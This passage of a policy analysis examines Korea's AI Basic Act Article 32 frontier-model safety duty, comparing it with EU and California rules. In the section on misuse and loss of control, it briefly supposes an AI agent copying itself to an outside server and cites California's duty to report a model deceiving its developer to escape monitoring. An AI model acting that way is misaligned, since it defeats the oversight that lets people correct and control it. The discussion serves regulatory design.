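The August draft of the notice also includes the three incident deadlines and would make them binding. The 2025 draft had a single seven-day deadline for serious incidents and required annual submissions, according to Baker Botts. Neither Eichen nor BSA mentions annual submissions, so the ministry may have dropped the requirement.

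The three-month filing period is generous. A developer that determines on 1 March that its model qualifies can release it on 15 March and file as late as 1 June. The published accounts mention no requirement for the ministry's approval before release. Because the period starts when the developer makes its own determination, a slow or reluctant company gets more time.

BSA considers the incident deadlines too short. It says 15 days may not be enough to find the cause of an accident, measure the damage and remove the remaining danger, and that engineers should be fixing the system instead of writing reports. It also points out that the draft doesn't say whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened or has confirmed it. BSA wants them to start at confirmation, but then a company could delay the report by investigating slowly. A better rule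 would require a very short first report once the company has good reason to believe that a serious incident has occurred, and let it add the cause later.

BSA's best argument is that the draft could encourage companies to identify fewer risks in their assessments. The draft defines an incident partly as a "risk" that has materialized, so a company that identifies fewer risks might have fewer incidents to report. The ministry could avoid this by listing reportable events itself.

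BSA asked MSIT to postpone the notice until a working group finishes reviewing the Act. The ministry set up the group in March 2026 with academics, industry associations and civil society organizations, and BSA expects it to consider whether the compute threshold is still appropriate. BSA takes part in the group and partly represents companies that the duty could bind, since its members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Companies can reasonably want to avoid building a compliance system twice, but routine penalties are already suspended, and further delay would also leave the content of the duty unsettled.

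### Who reads the filings?

Article 32 requires developers to submit the results to the minister. It is unclear whether MSIT will pass them to Korea's AISI, the obvious body to read them.

The government set up AISI in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the Act, and Article 12 now gives AISI a legal basis. The institute belongs to ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. According to Jie, AISI will oversee assessments of safety and trust. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes it as building a national system for evaluating AI safety. Its staff also follow foreign rules closely. 최, 송 and colleagues produced *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

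An official without technical training can check that a filing is complete, but only specialists, ideally with access to the model, can judge whether a developer properly tested its model's ability to help someone make biological weapons. If AISI received only the documents, it would have to trust the developer's account of its own tests.

Money may also be a problem. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that MSIT's planned 2027 budget has more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) for AI safety and trust, according to figures that member of parliament Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry. The 224-fold gap in the headline exaggerates the problem somewhat, since data centers cost far more than evaluators. But $20 million is not much for all of the ministry's safety and trust work if Korea wants to test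 frontier models independently.

### No known list of models

The best official evidence on which models Article 32 covers is nearly a year old. Jie reported on 22 January 2026 that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria. The ministry is not known to have publicly named a covered model since then, and no filing under Article 32 is public.

The January view probably did not rest on compute alone. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated in 2025 that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. If that estimate is roughly right, the government must have either thought that Grok 4 failed one of the other conditions or declined to accept an outside estimate as proof. The ministry hasn't published its reasoning.

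Developers have released more capable models since January, and at least one of them has very likely passed the 10^26 threshold. It is less clear whether the ministry also considers such models state of the art and a serious, widespread risk. Korean developers are less likely to be affected. The example models in Naver's 2024 voluntary framework, for instance, were far below the threshold.

A company that supplies a hiring tool, which is treated as high-impact AI, must publish the main points of its risk management plan. Oddly, no such duty for developers of frontier models appears in published accounts of Article 32. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether no model qualifies, developers have filed privately, or developers have ignored the law. MSIT could clear this up without revealing secrets by publishing the number of filings and the names of the models.

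### What the EU and California add

Korea was the first country to impose such a safety duty, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI had applied since August 2025, as Lee notes. Korean officials nonetheless described the duty as a world first, according to Jie.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The 200-billion-parameter model that Korea's rule doesn't cover used 3.6 times that many. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach the EU's threshold at about 56 billion parameters. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

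artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes how the EU code's safety chapter emphasizes assessment before a model reaches the market. The code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses the same computing threshold as Korea, 10^26 operations, but doesn't require the model to be state of the art. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

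| | Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26, plus conditions on technology and risk | 10^25, as a presumption | 10^26 |
| Public disclosure | No known duty to publish safety results | Limited | Safety framework and release reports |
| Protecting model weights | Security flaws are among the risks to assess | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Framework covers security of unreleased weights |
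| First report of a serious incident | 24 hours in the draft notice | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Korea would have the fastest fixed deadline for most incidents. BSA contrasts it with the EU's deadlines of two to 15 days, but those apply to high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

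Korea's sanction is by far the weakest. A company that fails to file or leaves out a label is fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem, and the grace period generally suspends those fines for now.

### Misuse, loss of control, theft and internal use

Article 32 is strongest on misuse. It requires developers to look for ways people could misuse a model, test it with red teams and reduce the risks they find. But none of the published accounts lists weapons or cyberattacks as subjects developers must cover, or gives a test result that should stop a release. A developer could discover that its model helps people make a pathogen, add a filter, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to set a risk threshold in advance and stop if they could not stay below it.

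The guidelines list loss of control as an example of a safety incident. That is an improvement on Japan's current law, which requires no such report. But the August draft counts an event as an incident only if a risk has materialized or public safety has been seriously harmed, so the most useful warnings could still go unreported. If an agent copied itself to an outside server and engineers deleted the copy before it did anything, the developer could argue that nothing reportable had happened.

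BSA's proposal to limit reports to deaths, serious injuries and major property damage would widen this gap. California requires developers to report at least one kind of near miss. If a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, the developer must report it when the behavior occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Stolen model weights may cause harm long after the theft. A thief can remove the safeguards and run the model for months before using it in an attack. Korean developers are supposed to identify security vulnerabilities, but Eichen's summary includes no specific duty to protect weights. It does list the exposure of "sensitive information" as an incident, which might include weights. The ministry should state explicitly that it does, because a government that learns of a theft immediately can warn likely targets.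 California's definition of an incident has a similar weakness, since it covers a theft only once the theft has caused harm such as death or injury.

The law is least clear about **internal use before release**. Article 32 covers the whole life cycle, which seems to include the months when a laboratory uses a new model to write code or do research. But the Act covers developers that provide their AI, and foreign companies only if they affect the Korean market or users in Korea, so an American laboratory that uses a model only internally could argue that it has no duty to Korea yet. Once it releases the model, it has to document the risks of a development stage that has already ended. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

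### Compute as a stand-in for danger

ITIF calls compute thresholds "blunt" and prefers oversight based on how AI performs. Critics cited by Lee similarly complain that the Act focuses on assessments and documents, with little attention to whether the resulting system is safe.

Training compute is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse as training methods improve. A small model can also learn from the answers of a large one. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but Article 32 would no longer apply to it. Japan's working group, which has not yet chosen a threshold, has the same concern.

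One practical argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it in advance, which gives them time to prepare tests and hire staff. Capabilities become clear only later, and according to a recital in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. Chips, electricity bills and logs also provide evidence of compute, which makes it harder to dispute than the result of a capability test.

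This is a good argument for using compute to decide who has to start testing, but a poor one for exempting every model below the threshold. The EU sensibly presumes risk above its threshold and lets the Commission add models below it.

Korea's safety duties apply only to a model that meets every condition on compute, technology and risk. The technology and risk conditions can therefore exempt a large, harmless model, but they can't bring in a smaller, dangerous one. They also make the compute threshold less useful for planning, since a developer that knows its model will pass 10^26 floating-point operations still doesn't know whether the ministry will consider it risky enough. Min predicted in 2025 that a threshold ten times the EU's would cover very few models, and the government's January count, which found none, supports that prediction.

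### A bill to let the state designate models

On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers proposed an amendment that could fill part of this gap. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to 안. The sponsors argue that the current Act lacks adequate systems for managing the safety of such models and responding to cyber threats. They say they want to protect critical infrastructure and the public.

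A power to designate models would let officials act on evidence about a model's abilities, whatever its training compute. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be unusually good at breaking into power grids, the government could supervise it without lowering the threshold for all models. Designation would also end the developer's uncertainty, because the developer would receive a decision and would not have to interpret "state of the art".

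The power to designate models could also be misused or applied inconsistently. "National security" is a broad phrase, so a ministry under political pressure might designate a foreign competitor's model but not a similar Korean one. The law should therefore require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Officials would also need a way to test models before designating them, which would give AISI a much clearer role than it has under Article 32.

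안's account does not describe the criteria for designation, the duties that would follow or any penalties. The bill would amend the AI Basic Act, which the National AI Strategy Committee prefers to passing new laws. But it would also add duties for companies, which the committee is reluctant to do, so the government may not support it.
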